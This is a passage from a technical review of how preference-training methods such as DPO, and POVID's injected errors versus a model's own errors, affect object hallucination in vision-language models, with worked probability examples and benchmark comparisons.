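All of the benefit comes from making "plate" more probable, though, and supervised fine-tuning on the correct caption also does this. Fine-tuning moves the logits along $e_w-p$, so a step of the same size raises the logit of "plate" by 0.325 and lowers that of "fork" by 0.30. The log-odds of "plate" over "fork" rise by 0.625, compared with 0.5 from the injected pair, so adding the rejected answer makes the training slightly worse in this example.

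### The squeezing effect

The reason is in the other half of the DPO step, the push against the rejected word. That half moves the logits along $p-e_l$. It lowers the rejected word's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to the word's current probability, so the likeliest word gets the largest boost. Splitting the step of 0.5 into its halves gives these changes in the logits:

| | plate | fork | fishing pole | log-odds of plate over fork |
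|---|---|---|---|---|
| push towards "plate" | +0.325 | −0.300 | −0.025 | +0.625 |
| push against "fishing pole" | +0.175 | +0.300 | −0.475 | −0.125 |
| push against "fork" | +0.175 | −0.200 | +0.025 | +0.375 |

If the model received only the push against "fishing pole", the probability of "fork" would rise from 0.60 to 0.64 and that of "plate" would fall from 0.35 to 0.33. Training against an error the model hardly ever makes would strengthen the error it does make. If the model received only the push against "fork", the probability of "plate" would rise from 0.35 to 0.43.

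Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, a training step against one output always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other output. More generally, likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger if the model is already confident, and stronger still if the rejected output was already improbable. An improbable output has almost no probability to lose, so the most likely output's gain has to come from the remaining candidates, including the correct one.

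In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, nearly every answer they tracked became less probable, including paraphrases of the preferred answer. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next word at each position in the preferred answer. (POVID's second stage builds its rejected answers in the same way, but with a noisy image.) The total log-probability of these words rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The most likely words need not be correct, and Ren and Sutherland warn that the effect reinforces whatever bias the model already had. Their models didn't process images, but if a vision-language model behaves in the same way and is biased towards "fork", then "fork" becomes more probable.

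Squeezing doesn't occur in the first table because both words follow the same text, so the two halves of the step act on the same logits and $p$ cancels. Once the two answers differ, the model predicts later words from different preceding text, and the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland say squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, and leave the cases in between to future work.

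The position of the false word in an injected error therefore matters. If "fishing pole" is the first word that differs from the correct caption, it causes no squeezing at that position. In POVID's boat example, all the fishing poles come after the captions have diverged, but much of the preceding text is still similar, so some of the effect probably cancels. When HALVA turns a skate park into a roller rink, the contexts have much less in common. But HALVA's loss pushes only weakly against a phrase to which the model assigns a low probability, which should limit the damage.

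Preference training can move probability away from the preferred answer, sometimes to answers with the opposite meaning. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) finds that this happens when the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers are similar, and that removing the most similar pairs can prevent it. A caption with a few injected errors closely resembles the original, so training on that pair may carry this risk. Pairing a model's own caption with a version that has a few of its errors corrected may carry the same risk, so this isn't a reason to prefer either kind of pair.

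Squeezing can still occur later in training when the rejected answers are the model's own errors. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that rejected answers become improbable as DPO goes on, which strengthens the effect late in training. In the plate example, this would do little harm if "fork" were the rejected word, because by the time "fork" became rare, "plate" would be the most likely word and would gain from the squeeze. If "fishing pole" were the rejected word, it would be rare from the start, when "fork" is still the most likely word, so the squeeze would raise the probability of "fork" instead.

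Ren and Sutherland also found that squeezing gets worse the longer a model has trained on the preferred answers before DPO. POVID starts from a LLaVA model that has already trained on them. Ren and Sutherland suggest fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers first, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins. This weakened squeezing in their experiments. With injected errors, it would mean teaching the model to write "fishing pole" and then training it not to. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the optimizer. It attributes squeezing to pushes against rejected answers that grow fastest where the loss curves most steeply, and its training method penalizes such curvature.

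Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply this analysis to vision-language models. They call a rejected answer to which the model gives almost no probability an "easy negative". DPO does reduce its push once the trained model separates a pair well, but they argue that it reduces it too little for moderately easy negatives. At the start it doesn't reduce it at all, because the factor is one half for every pair. They therefore multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by a "cooling weight":

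$$w_c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)-\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

The cooling weight depends on $\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)$, the rejected answer's mean log-probability per token. An answer counts as easy if this value is below the threshold $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight changes around that threshold. The method also takes most of its rejected answers from the model in training. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it scored 142.6 on CIDEr, against 136.9 for ordinary DPO. CIDEr measures how closely captions match human ones but doesn't count hallucinations. The paper attributes most of the gains to the cooling weight.

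The cooling weight should work well for answers that are improbable throughout, but it would miss a typical injected error. The umbrella caption's mean was higher than that of a caption the model wrote itself, so any threshold that keeps the model's own captions would keep this one at nearly full strength. To catch such errors, the weight would have to apply to single words or phrases, as it effectively does in HALVA.

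### An attempted proof

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu and colleagues claim that a model's dominant hallucinations remain dominant after off-policy training. They support this with an inequality, which they call Remark 4.1. Let $h$ be the model's likeliest next token, and suppose that it is false. Let $z$ be the token in the training answer and $c$ any other correct token. Write $d_t=p_h-p_c$ for the false token's lead over $c$ after $t$ steps of off-policy training. The remark is then that

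$$0\le d_t\le d_{t+1}$$

so the lead never shrinks, and $c$ never overtakes $h$.

This analysis gives little evidence about injected errors, because it covers a cross-entropy step, that is, supervised fine-tuning on one target token. The step has no rejected answer, so the analysis can't show whether "fork" or "fishing pole" would be better to reject. The step would also look the same if the trained model had written the target itself.

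The condition that $c$ differs from $z$ is a bigger problem, because it excludes the one word that training makes more probable. Suppose the example has "dish", another correct word, in place of "fishing pole", and the model is trained on "plate". The remark covers whether "dish" can overtake "fork", but "dish" doesn't need to, because "plate" overtakes "fork" after a single step of 0.5, with 0.50 against 0.45.

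The inequality also fails for "dish". The lead of "fork" over "dish" shrinks in that same step from 0.55 to 0.40, because a cross-entropy step lowers the logits of all the other words in proportion to their probabilities, so it lowers the most likely one most. The lead has to shrink eventually in any case, because as "plate" approaches a probability of one, "fork" and "dish" both approach zero, and so does the difference between them. But "fork" stays ahead of "dish" if the steps are small.

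Yu and colleagues illustrate their claim with a question whose correct answer contains the token "2". In the illustration, a false token still ranks above "2" after off-policy training but ranks below it after on-policy training. But if the off-policy training answer has "2" at that position, "2" is the target and the remark doesn't apply to it. Their experiment on off-policy data doesn't resolve the question either, because it replaces only the preferred answers and keeps rejected answers that the model wrote. The squeezing effect is a better basis for the worry about injected errors, because it involves the rejected answer and depends on how improbable that answer is.

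### Can a lesson about one error carry over to another?

The best reply to Yang and colleagues is that "fork" and "fishing pole" aren't independent. A model computes both from the same parameters, so training against one may change the other. Ren and Sutherland give a formula for this. If the model takes one small training step on an example $\chi_u$, the log-probabilities for another example $\chi_o$ change by approximately

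$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid\chi_o)\approx-\eta\,A(\chi_o)\,K(\chi_o,\chi_u)\,G(\chi_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G$ is the push on the logits that comes from the loss, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. $K$ measures how strongly a change made for one example affects the other. The plate example assumed that each logit affects only itself. The reply to Yang and colleagues amounts to saying that $K$ is large between a fishing pole that isn't in one photograph and a fork that isn't in another.

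That is plausible. A model may mention both objects because it relies on which objects usually go together and pays too little attention to the image. If training against the fishing pole makes it rely more on the image, "fork" should become less probable too. The injected object therefore doesn't have to be the one the model would have named, as long as both errors have the same cause. Zhou and colleagues' choice of typical errors for POVID fits this reasoning.

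There is some evidence that DPO's effects spread beyond the exact words in the data. Ren and Sutherland had ChatGPT rephrase the preferred and rejected answers, then tracked the probabilities of the rephrased versions without training on them. The rephrased rejected answers lost probability faster than the rephrased preferred ones, in models of several sizes from two families. But a paraphrase makes much the same statement in reply to the same prompt. To get from the fishing pole to the fork, the effect would have to spread to a different image, sentence and object.

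Another of their findings suggests that the model may be learning about style. When they fine-tuned a model on one answer and measured the effect on others, all the answers written by ChatGPT behaved as if they were very similar, however much their meanings differed. They suggest that the phrases a language model tends to use act as a kind of "fingerprint". If the preferred and rejected answers come from writers with different fingerprints, a model could learn to tell the writers apart without learning anything about images. HALVA mostly avoids this because Gemini writes both descriptions. POVID's pairs have two writers, although GPT-4V copies much of the wording.

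In the closest test of transfer, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to notice and fix their own mistakes while working through a problem. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss, so the models learned to react to errors without learning to make them.

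Wu and colleagues took more care than most to make the injected errors realistic. They looked at the mistakes models make in multiplication, such as failing to carry a digit, and wrote a program that produces the same kinds of mistakes. They then took 100 solutions containing a model's own mistake and sampled 10,000 candidate errors from the program for each. The program reproduced the model's mistake token for token in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. No comparable figure exists for POVID's or HALVA's errors.

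To test the trained models, the researchers cut off a solution right after its first error and let the model continue. Some errors were injected by the program, while others were natural errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On multiplication, Gemma recognized 83% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Qwen recognized more of the natural errors (78%, against 100% of the injected ones), but it corrected only 40% of them, against 99% of the injected ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the wrong step. On Sudoku, Qwen recognized 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of the natural ones.

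Wu and colleagues found the drop even in Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. They chose Sudoku partly to test one possible explanation, that a model makes mistakes just where it can't tell right from wrong, so natural errors are harder to spot whatever the training data. They conclude that the model's errors depend on context, because it makes particular mistakes in particular places and the program inserts plausible ones at random.

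If the same holds for captions, GPT-4V would have to write "fork" for the photographs where the trained model would also wrongly mention one, not just somewhere in the data. This makes it harder to defend injection by arguing that the injected errors are typical.

The experiment differs from preference training, however. It used no preference pairs or images, and the models had to recognize an error already on the page, whereas DPO is meant to make a model less likely to produce the error. Injection also helped a little, raising accuracy by about ten percentage points on Sudoku for two of the three models, though by less than five on multiplication. The result is therefore evidence against easy transfer from injected errors to natural ones, but it doesn't rule out transfer in captioning. POVID and HALVA both reduce LLaVA's hallucinations on several benchmarks, so the model learns something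 from their pairs, whether from the injected errors or the correct captions.

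## Why can a correct answer written by another model be hard to learn?

If a stronger model corrects the trained model's caption or writes a new one, the rejected answer contains an error the trained model made itself, so the objection to injected errors doesn't apply. But the preferred answer now contains text unfamiliar to the trained model. Yang and colleagues argue that a model can't learn a preferred answer it would hardly ever have written. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*.

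### The argument from the KL divergence

Yang and colleagues start from the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the trained model's answers. If the trained model gives an answer some fixed probability while the reference model's probability for it shrinks towards zero, the ratio inside the logarithm grows without limit, and so does the divergence (their Fact 1). An infinite KL penalty would outweigh any finite reward, so they conclude that a preferred answer with near-zero reference probability can "never" be learned.

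They add that only DPO has this problem, because PPO trains on answers that the current model has just written. But PPO's objective contains the same penalty and so creates the same barrier, which PPO doesn't run into only because it never has to learn an answer from elsewhere.

Yu and colleagues argue from the exact solution of the objective, which they write in a more general form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto f_x\big(r(x,y)\big)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

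The function $f_x$ turns the reward into a weight and never decreases as the reward rises. Training therefore reweights the answers that the reference model already gives. If the weight has an upper bound, an answer with almost no probability before training has almost none afterwards. For example, picking the best of 64 sampled answers can't multiply any answer's probability by more than 64, so an answer with one chance in a billion stays rarer than one in ten million. Yu and colleagues think that ground-truth answers and GPT's revisions usually have almost no probability under the reference model.

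### What does an improbable answer cost?

A near-zero probability is not zero. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so every answer has some too, and the divergence stays finite. Suppose the preferred answer has a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ and training raises it to 10%, taking the probability from all other answers in proportion. The divergence is

$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-30}}+0.9\,\ln 0.9\approx 6.6$$

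in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.66 units of reward. It grows only with the logarithm of the improbability, so an answer with a reference probability of $10^{-60}$ would cost about 13.5 nats.

The reward must be large to outweigh this penalty, though. The model would give the answer a tenth of the time, so the answer's reward must exceed that of the others by more than 6.6 to offset a penalty of 0.66. At the exact solution, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, but its probability is still only about $2\times10^{-26}$. To be as likely as all other answers combined, it needs an advantage of about 6.9.

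In the Bradley–Terry model, an advantage of 1 means that a judge prefers the answer 73% of the time, and 6.9 means 99.9%. A judge might well prefer a correct caption to one with an invented bench 999 times out of 1,000. But the advantage has to hold against every other answer, including correct captions in the trained model's style, and no judge would prefer GPT-4V's caption to those so consistently. The optimal model would therefore mostly write correct captions in the trained model's style.

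That would be a good result, and it shows what is wrong with applying Fact 1 to whole answers. The 100-token caption in the earlier example had a probability of about $4\times10^{-31}$ under the model that wrote it. Raising that to 10% would take 6.7 nats, slightly more than for the unfamiliar answer above. But the model doesn't need to repeat one exact caption. If a quarter of its captions for the photograph of the woman on the phone leave out the bench, raising that share to a half takes only 0.14 nats, or 0.014 units of reward. The objective easily allows this change, but whether training on another writer's caption produces it depends on how far that training generalizes to the model's own correct captions.

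The divergence penalty also depends on how much the other model changes the answer. The divergence between two models is a sum over token positions, each weighted by how often the trained model reaches it. Yang and colleagues tell GPT-4V to make minimal revisions, so many sentences stay as the trained model wrote them. If the revision changes "fork" to "plate" and the model already gives "plate" a probability of 0.35, doubling that probability adds 0.25 nats each time the model reaches that point. If the revision uses a word that the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000, raising that probability to one half adds 5.1 nats. The penalty is therefore larger for unfamiliar wording, whether or not the statement is true.

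### Does DPO reach the optimum?

These calculations concern the best model under the objective, which DPO doesn't necessarily reach. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and the older objective have the same optimum, but excludes cases where the loss keeps falling as a reward goes to infinity. This happens if one answer always wins, because the Bradley–Terry model can match a preference of 100% only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal model then gives the losing answer zero probability, however large the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty.

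Having too few labels can make a preference look certain when it isn't. Suppose 80% of judges would prefer one answer. The reward gap is then $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, and with $\beta=0.1$ the optimum multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about a million. But if the dataset contains only one judgment, and it favours the more popular answer, the estimated preference is 100% and the DPO objective puts no limit on how far the ratio can grow.

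Hallucination data usually has this form by design, because the ground-truth or corrected answer is always the preferred one. The penalty is therefore weakest in the data that Yang and colleagues discuss, and the weight that Yu and colleagues assume to be bounded is unbounded.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrate the effect with three possible answers, a, b and c, and one comparison of each pair. Answer a beats both others, and b beats c. They trained a tiny softmax model on these comparisons for 18,000 steps, repeating each run ten times. DPO pushed the probability of a towards 1 at every penalty strength they tried, so the penalty failed. However, the experiment doesn't show a model learning an answer that was extremely improbable at the start.

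They propose a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), to make the penalty work again:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The logarithm measures how far training has shifted the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Increasing it always lowers DPO's loss, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a target value. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, so IPO multiplies the ratio by $e^5$, about 148, and then stops. Yang and colleagues' argument fits IPO better than DPO, since a factor of 148 does little for an answer that starts with a probability of $10^{-30}$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses IPO and further assumes that the sampling process gives every possible answer some probability, a condition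 that a dataset with two captions per photograph can't come close to meeting.

The missing answers matter because the DPO loss doesn't determine where probability goes outside the pair. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset contains a single pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. If the trained model gives these answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is

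$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$, however small $a$ is. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, although the third answer appears in neither the data nor the reference model's output. The older objective would rule this model out because the third answer's reference probability is zero. This example contradicts Yu and colleagues' claim that DPO changes only the probabilities of answers the reference model might give.

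The example proves that such a solution exists, but training may not find it. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible answers, where the data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO avoided this error even though its reward model also overrated some unseen answers. PPO samples answers from the current model during training, so its KL penalty also applies to answers outside the data.

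They also found that DPO failed badly on a real task, solving programming-contest problems. Code Llama 34B, fine-tuned on such problems, solved 15.2% of the test problems when the researchers submitted up to ten programs per problem. They then trained it with DPO for one epoch, using the dataset's correct programs as preferred answers and its incorrect ones as rejected answers. Afterward, the model solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code. Unfamiliar data can't be the whole explanation, because DPO on newly generated programs reached only 3.2%, still far below the original 15.2%.

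Other work also reports that the penalty holds DPO back too little. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) found that training on dialogue preferences with either DPO or IPO made models worse at mathematics and common-sense sentence completion. It attributes this to a failure of KL regularization, and its results suggest that IPO doesn't fully fix the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, cites a proposal to replace the KL divergence with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages probability ratios without taking their logarithm. For the answer raised from $10^{-30}$ to 10%, that divergence would be about $10^{28}$ instead of 6.6, so "never" would be close to true with such a penalty.

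The DPO loss doesn't prevent a model from learning an improbable answer. In practice, however, developers stop training after a few passes through the data, and the learning rate and number of steps may do more than $\beta$ to keep the model near its starting point. Whether the model learns the answer then depends on what those few steps change.

### Why the push can fade too early

Yang and colleagues also describe how DPO would fail during training. They expect a single step to raise the implicit reward of an off-policy preferred answer so much that the factor that scales the gradient falls from one half almost to zero. The answer would still be far too improbable for the model to produce it, and training would have nothing left to push with. (Their text writes the vanishing factor as $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, but the one in their gradient, and the one that shrinks, is $\sigma(r_l-r_w)$.)

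The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has risen relative to the reference model, so the training signal could weaken before the model becomes likely to write the preferred answer. Suppose that answer starts with a probability of $10^{-30}$ and the rejected answer's probability doesn't change. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor that scales the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05 once the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 29 nats. The answer's probability is then only about $4\times10^{-18}$, so the model still won't write it.

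Implicit reward also grows faster for improbable tokens than for probable ones. Suppose training raises a token's logit by 0.5. A token with probability 0.001 rises to 0.0016, and its log-probability increases by 0.50. A token with probability 0.9 rises to 0.94, and its log-probability increases by only 0.04. The rare token adds twelve times as much to the implicit reward, although the model still almost never produces it. An answer full of such tokens can therefore make the loss small before any of them becomes likely.

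The claim that one step is enough is less convincing. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO hardly changed the log-probabilities of revised answers. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times that change, so it can't have become very large if the log-probabilities stayed where they were. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the push fades gradually. A rise of 0.1 per token would look small in a plot of averages, but over 100 tokens it adds up to 10 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gives an implicit reward of 1 and reduces the factor from 0.5 to 0.27. As in the umbrella example, a fall in the rejected answer's probability can also shrink the factor.

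Xu and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar answers are harder to learn from. They used DPO to train a Llama 2 model, already fine-tuned on general instructions, on a public dataset of safety preferences whose answers it had not written. An automatic evaluator rated 55.4% of the trained model's answers safe. When they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO, the share rose to 71.8%, and helpfulness scores also rose. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller distribution shift, though fine-tuning on safe answers presumably also made the model safer directly. Yang and colleagues add a similar fine-tuning step on corrected captions before DPO.

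### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

DPO's loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −100, and training takes the preferred answer to −110 and the rejected one to −150. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward gap is 4 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.02, close to its minimum of zero. But the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred answer than before training.

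*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) treats the two halves of the DPO step as separate losses with the same weight. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small step along $g_w-g_l$ changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The first term is the gain from raising the preferred answer's probability. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's probability, which also lowers the preferred answer's if the two answers depend on the same parameters in similar ways. The preferred answer becomes less likely overall if the second term is larger.

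By this calculation, an unfamiliar preferred answer isn't especially likely to lose probability at first, because improbable tokens tend to have large gradients, which make $\|g_w\|^2$ large. This can change later in training, as the rejected answer's tokens become improbable and their gradients grow. That fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that preferred answers eventually lost probability in their DPO runs, though the squeezing effect also contributes to the drop.

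The harm depends on which answers gain the probability that the preferred answer loses. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls the shift benign if those answers are just as good, as when another caption without the bench becomes more likely. In one of the paper's experiments, training a language model to refuse unsafe requests moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Training a captioning model could similarly move probability from a correct caption to one with a different hallucination.

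Yang and colleagues observed falling preferred likelihoods too and found that they hurt performance. To prevent this, they add an anchor, a loss term that they take from mDPO, an earlier preference method for vision-language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Anc}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\delta\right)\right]$$

This term contains no rejected answer, so the model can lower it only by making the preferred answer more probable. They set $\delta$ to 0. The anchor's gradient is that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, multiplied by $\beta$ and by a factor that starts at one half. The factor rises to 0.73 if the answer's log-probability drops by 10 nats and falls to 0.27 if it gains 10 nats, so the anchor has more effect when the preferred answer has become less probable. But the factor depends on the answer's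 probability relative to its starting value, so the anchor too weakens before an answer that starts at $10^{-30}$ becomes common.

When Yang and colleagues removed the anchor from their full method for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination rate on AMBER rose from 11.6% to 13.2% and coverage fell from 47.9% to 45.6%. The share of answers that got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence rose much more, from 0.6% to 6.7%. With the 13B model, the hallucination rate rose by 0.7 points and the repetition rate rose from 0.8% to 4.6%. The anchor seems to do more to keep the text coherent than to remove false objects.

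### Learning the writer's style instead of the facts

If two writers produced a pair, the model can also lower the loss by learning their styles instead of the facts. When GPT-4V writes every preferred caption from scratch and the trained model writes every rejected one, many small differences in style can outweigh one false word. Suppose 20 tokens typical of GPT-4V each gain 1 nat and 20 tokens typical of the trained model each lose 1 nat. The gap grows by 40 nats, while lowering the probability of "bench" from 0.6 to 0.1 would add only 1.8. With $\beta=0.1$, the 40-nat increase reduces the factor that scales the gradient from 0.5 to 0.018, so once the model has learned the style, the pair's training signal against "bench" has less than 4% of its original strength.

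The two models' styles also differ in the same ways throughout the dataset, while the errors vary. One pair may include a bench that isn't in the image, and the next a wrong colour. Training updates towards GPT-4V's style therefore add up from pair to pair, while updates against particular errors have less in common.

This is consistent with the claim that another writer's answer is hard to learn, because the model can lower the loss without becoming able to write like GPT-4V. It only has to shift the relative probabilities enough to tell the two writers apart.

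Yu and colleagues' training procedure shows that a model can learn some features of another writer's answers. In the first round, which they use mainly to make answers longer, ground-truth answers are preferred and the model's own hallucinated answers are rejected. In an example from the 13B model, this round made the answer longer but left the hallucination in place, and a further round with ground-truth answers also made the model repeat itself. The example shows that DPO can change how a model writes without correcting what it says about the image. One example can't show that the model learned length instead of accuracy, and on Object HalBench the first round did reduce the 7B model's CHAIRs, from 55.00 to 48.67.

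Corrections that change little make this shortcut less effective, because most of the preferred answer is still the trained model's own text. Injected pairs also largely avoid it, since the words both answers share can't differ in style. But the edits can still follow a pattern. If the external generator usually adds objects, as GPT-4V did with the fishing poles, the rejected captions will tend to be longer, and the model could lower the loss by learning to write shorter ones.

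## Does training on injected errors reduce hallucination?

POVID's own results suggest that training on injected errors reduces hallucination. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B with the full method reduced the share of its captions with a false object (CHAIRs) from 66.8% to 31.8%, and the share of mentioned objects that were false (CHAIRi) from 12.7% to 5.4%. Zhou and colleagues also ran DPO on the same base model with three other preference datasets. CHAIRs fell less in all three cases, to 44.6% with RLHF-V's human corrections, 54.0% with Sun and colleagues' human comparisons, and 56.3% with VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V ranks answers from 12 vision-language models.

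That comparison provides little evidence about training a model on its own errors, because models other than LLaVA-1.5-7B also wrote most of the rejected answers in the rival datasets. Zhou and colleagues ran a more relevant ablation, in which they trained with each of POVID's two kinds of rejected answer separately. In the table, POPE is a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image.

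| Rejected answers used in training | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (LLaVA-1.5-7B as released) | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 |
| GPT-4V's injected errors | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 |
| the model's own guesses from a noisy image | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 |
| both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 |

Injection alone accounts for 27 points of the 35-point drop in CHAIRs. Training on the model's own guesses, which should work better if Yang and colleagues are right, lowered CHAIRs by only 16 points and left POPE slightly worse than before training. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model is unlikely to benefit from injected errors.

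This comparison is weaker evidence that injected errors are better than a model's own errors, because the two runs differ in much more than which model made the errors. GPT-4V's rejected answers are complete texts that stay fixed during training. The noise-induced ones are one-token guesses that change as the model trains, and the loss penalizes them only for the noisy image. The amount of training may also differ, since Zhou and colleagues don't say how long they trained the noise-only model. The run with both kinds of error presumably had one more epoch than the run with injected errors alone, which might explain part of its lead.

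The ablation also lacks a run on the preferred answers alone. LLaVA had already trained on those captions, so another pass over them probably wouldn't cut CHAIRs by 27 points, but without that run we can't tell how much of the drop is due to GPT-4V's errors. The paper doesn't report coverage either, so CHAIR might have improved partly because the model described less.

### Why do later tests of POVID disagree?

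Two later papers retested POVID on LLaVA-1.5-7B, each alongside the model without POVID training. Yang and colleagues tested the model that POVID's designers had released, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, by Yu and colleagues, reports the other test.

| Test and model | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench CHAIRs | Object HalBench CHAIRi |
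|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, untrained | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.67 | 15.96 |
| Yang and colleagues, POVID | 34.3 | 51.3 | 50.67 | 15.28 |
| Yu and colleagues, untrained | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.00 | 16.02 |
| Yu and colleagues, POVID | 28.6 | 50.1 | 36.67 | 15.43 |

In the first test, POVID reduced hallucination only slightly. The rate on AMBER fell by 0.4 points, which is about four fewer descriptions with a hallucination across 1,004 images. On Object HalBench, which has 300 images, there were 15 fewer. In the second test, there were 61 fewer on AMBER and 55 fewer on Object HalBench. CHAIRs fell by 9% relative to the baseline in the first test and by 33% in the second, while Zhou and colleagues reported a fall of 52%.

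The AMBER scoring probably did not cause the disagreement, because the two papers report identical AMBER figures for untrained LLaVA, for HA-DPO and for RLAIF-V, a method in which the trained model writes both answers. Either both groups ran the benchmark in the same way, or Yu and colleagues reused those figures and tested POVID separately. Either way, the gap must come from something specific to POVID, such as a different copy of the trained model or a different decoding setting.

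The second test's Object HalBench figures are also odd. The number of captions with a false object fell by a third, but the share of false objects hardly moved. If the captions mentioned as many objects as before, each remaining bad caption would have to contain about 45% more false objects. The model may instead have written much shorter captions, or one of the two figures may be wrong. HA-DPO has the reverse problem in the same table. Its CHAIRs is close to the one Yang and colleagues found (53.33 against 54.00), but its CHAIRi is far lower (9.58 against 14.45).

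Zhou and colleagues started from a higher CHAIRs score than either retest (66.8 against about 55), so their CHAIR test must have differed from Object HalBench. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) examined the original CHAIR procedure and Object HalBench and found both very noisy. In its examples, each benchmark detected some false objects in a caption and missed others, so a method's score can depend on whether it removes the kinds of hallucination that the benchmark detects. Amirloo and colleagues left CHAIR out of their main results for this reason.

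POVID therefore seems to reduce hallucination somewhat, but how much is still very uncertain. The small effect in the first test deserves some weight because Yang and colleagues tested the released model, though they were promoting a rival method.

HALVA's results are more consistent. After HALVA training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 34.7% to 32.2% on AMBER and from 61% to 54% on MMHal-Bench, and its CHAIRs score on Object HalBench fell from 55.67 to 41.40. Coverage on AMBER rose from 51.6% to 53.0%, so HALVA didn't get these results by mentioning fewer objects. The 13B model improved less, with CHAIRs falling from 51.00 to 45.40 and the AMBER rate from 31.8% to 30.4%. Yang and colleagues tested the base models themselves but took the results for the trained models from the HALVA paper, so a difference of one or two points may mean nothing.

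### Why a ranking of methods can't settle it

RLAIF-V, which uses only the trained model's own answers, has a hallucination rate of 16.2% on AMBER, compared with 34.3% for POVID and 32.2% for HALVA. Yang and colleagues attribute this lower rate to RLAIF-V's on-policy pairs.

But the same table includes HA-DPO, which also rejects answers that the trained model wrote and prefers GPT-4's corrections of them. Its AMBER rate is 35.6%, worse than the untrained model's, and its CHAIRs on Object HalBench is 54.00, worse than POVID's 50.67. So some methods that reject the model's own errors do better than the injection methods, and others do worse. Yang and colleagues would attribute HA-DPO's results to its off-policy preferred answers. They may well be right, but then the table doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected answers. RLAIF-V also used 16,000 pairs to HA-DPO's 6,000, a different judge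 and several rounds of training.

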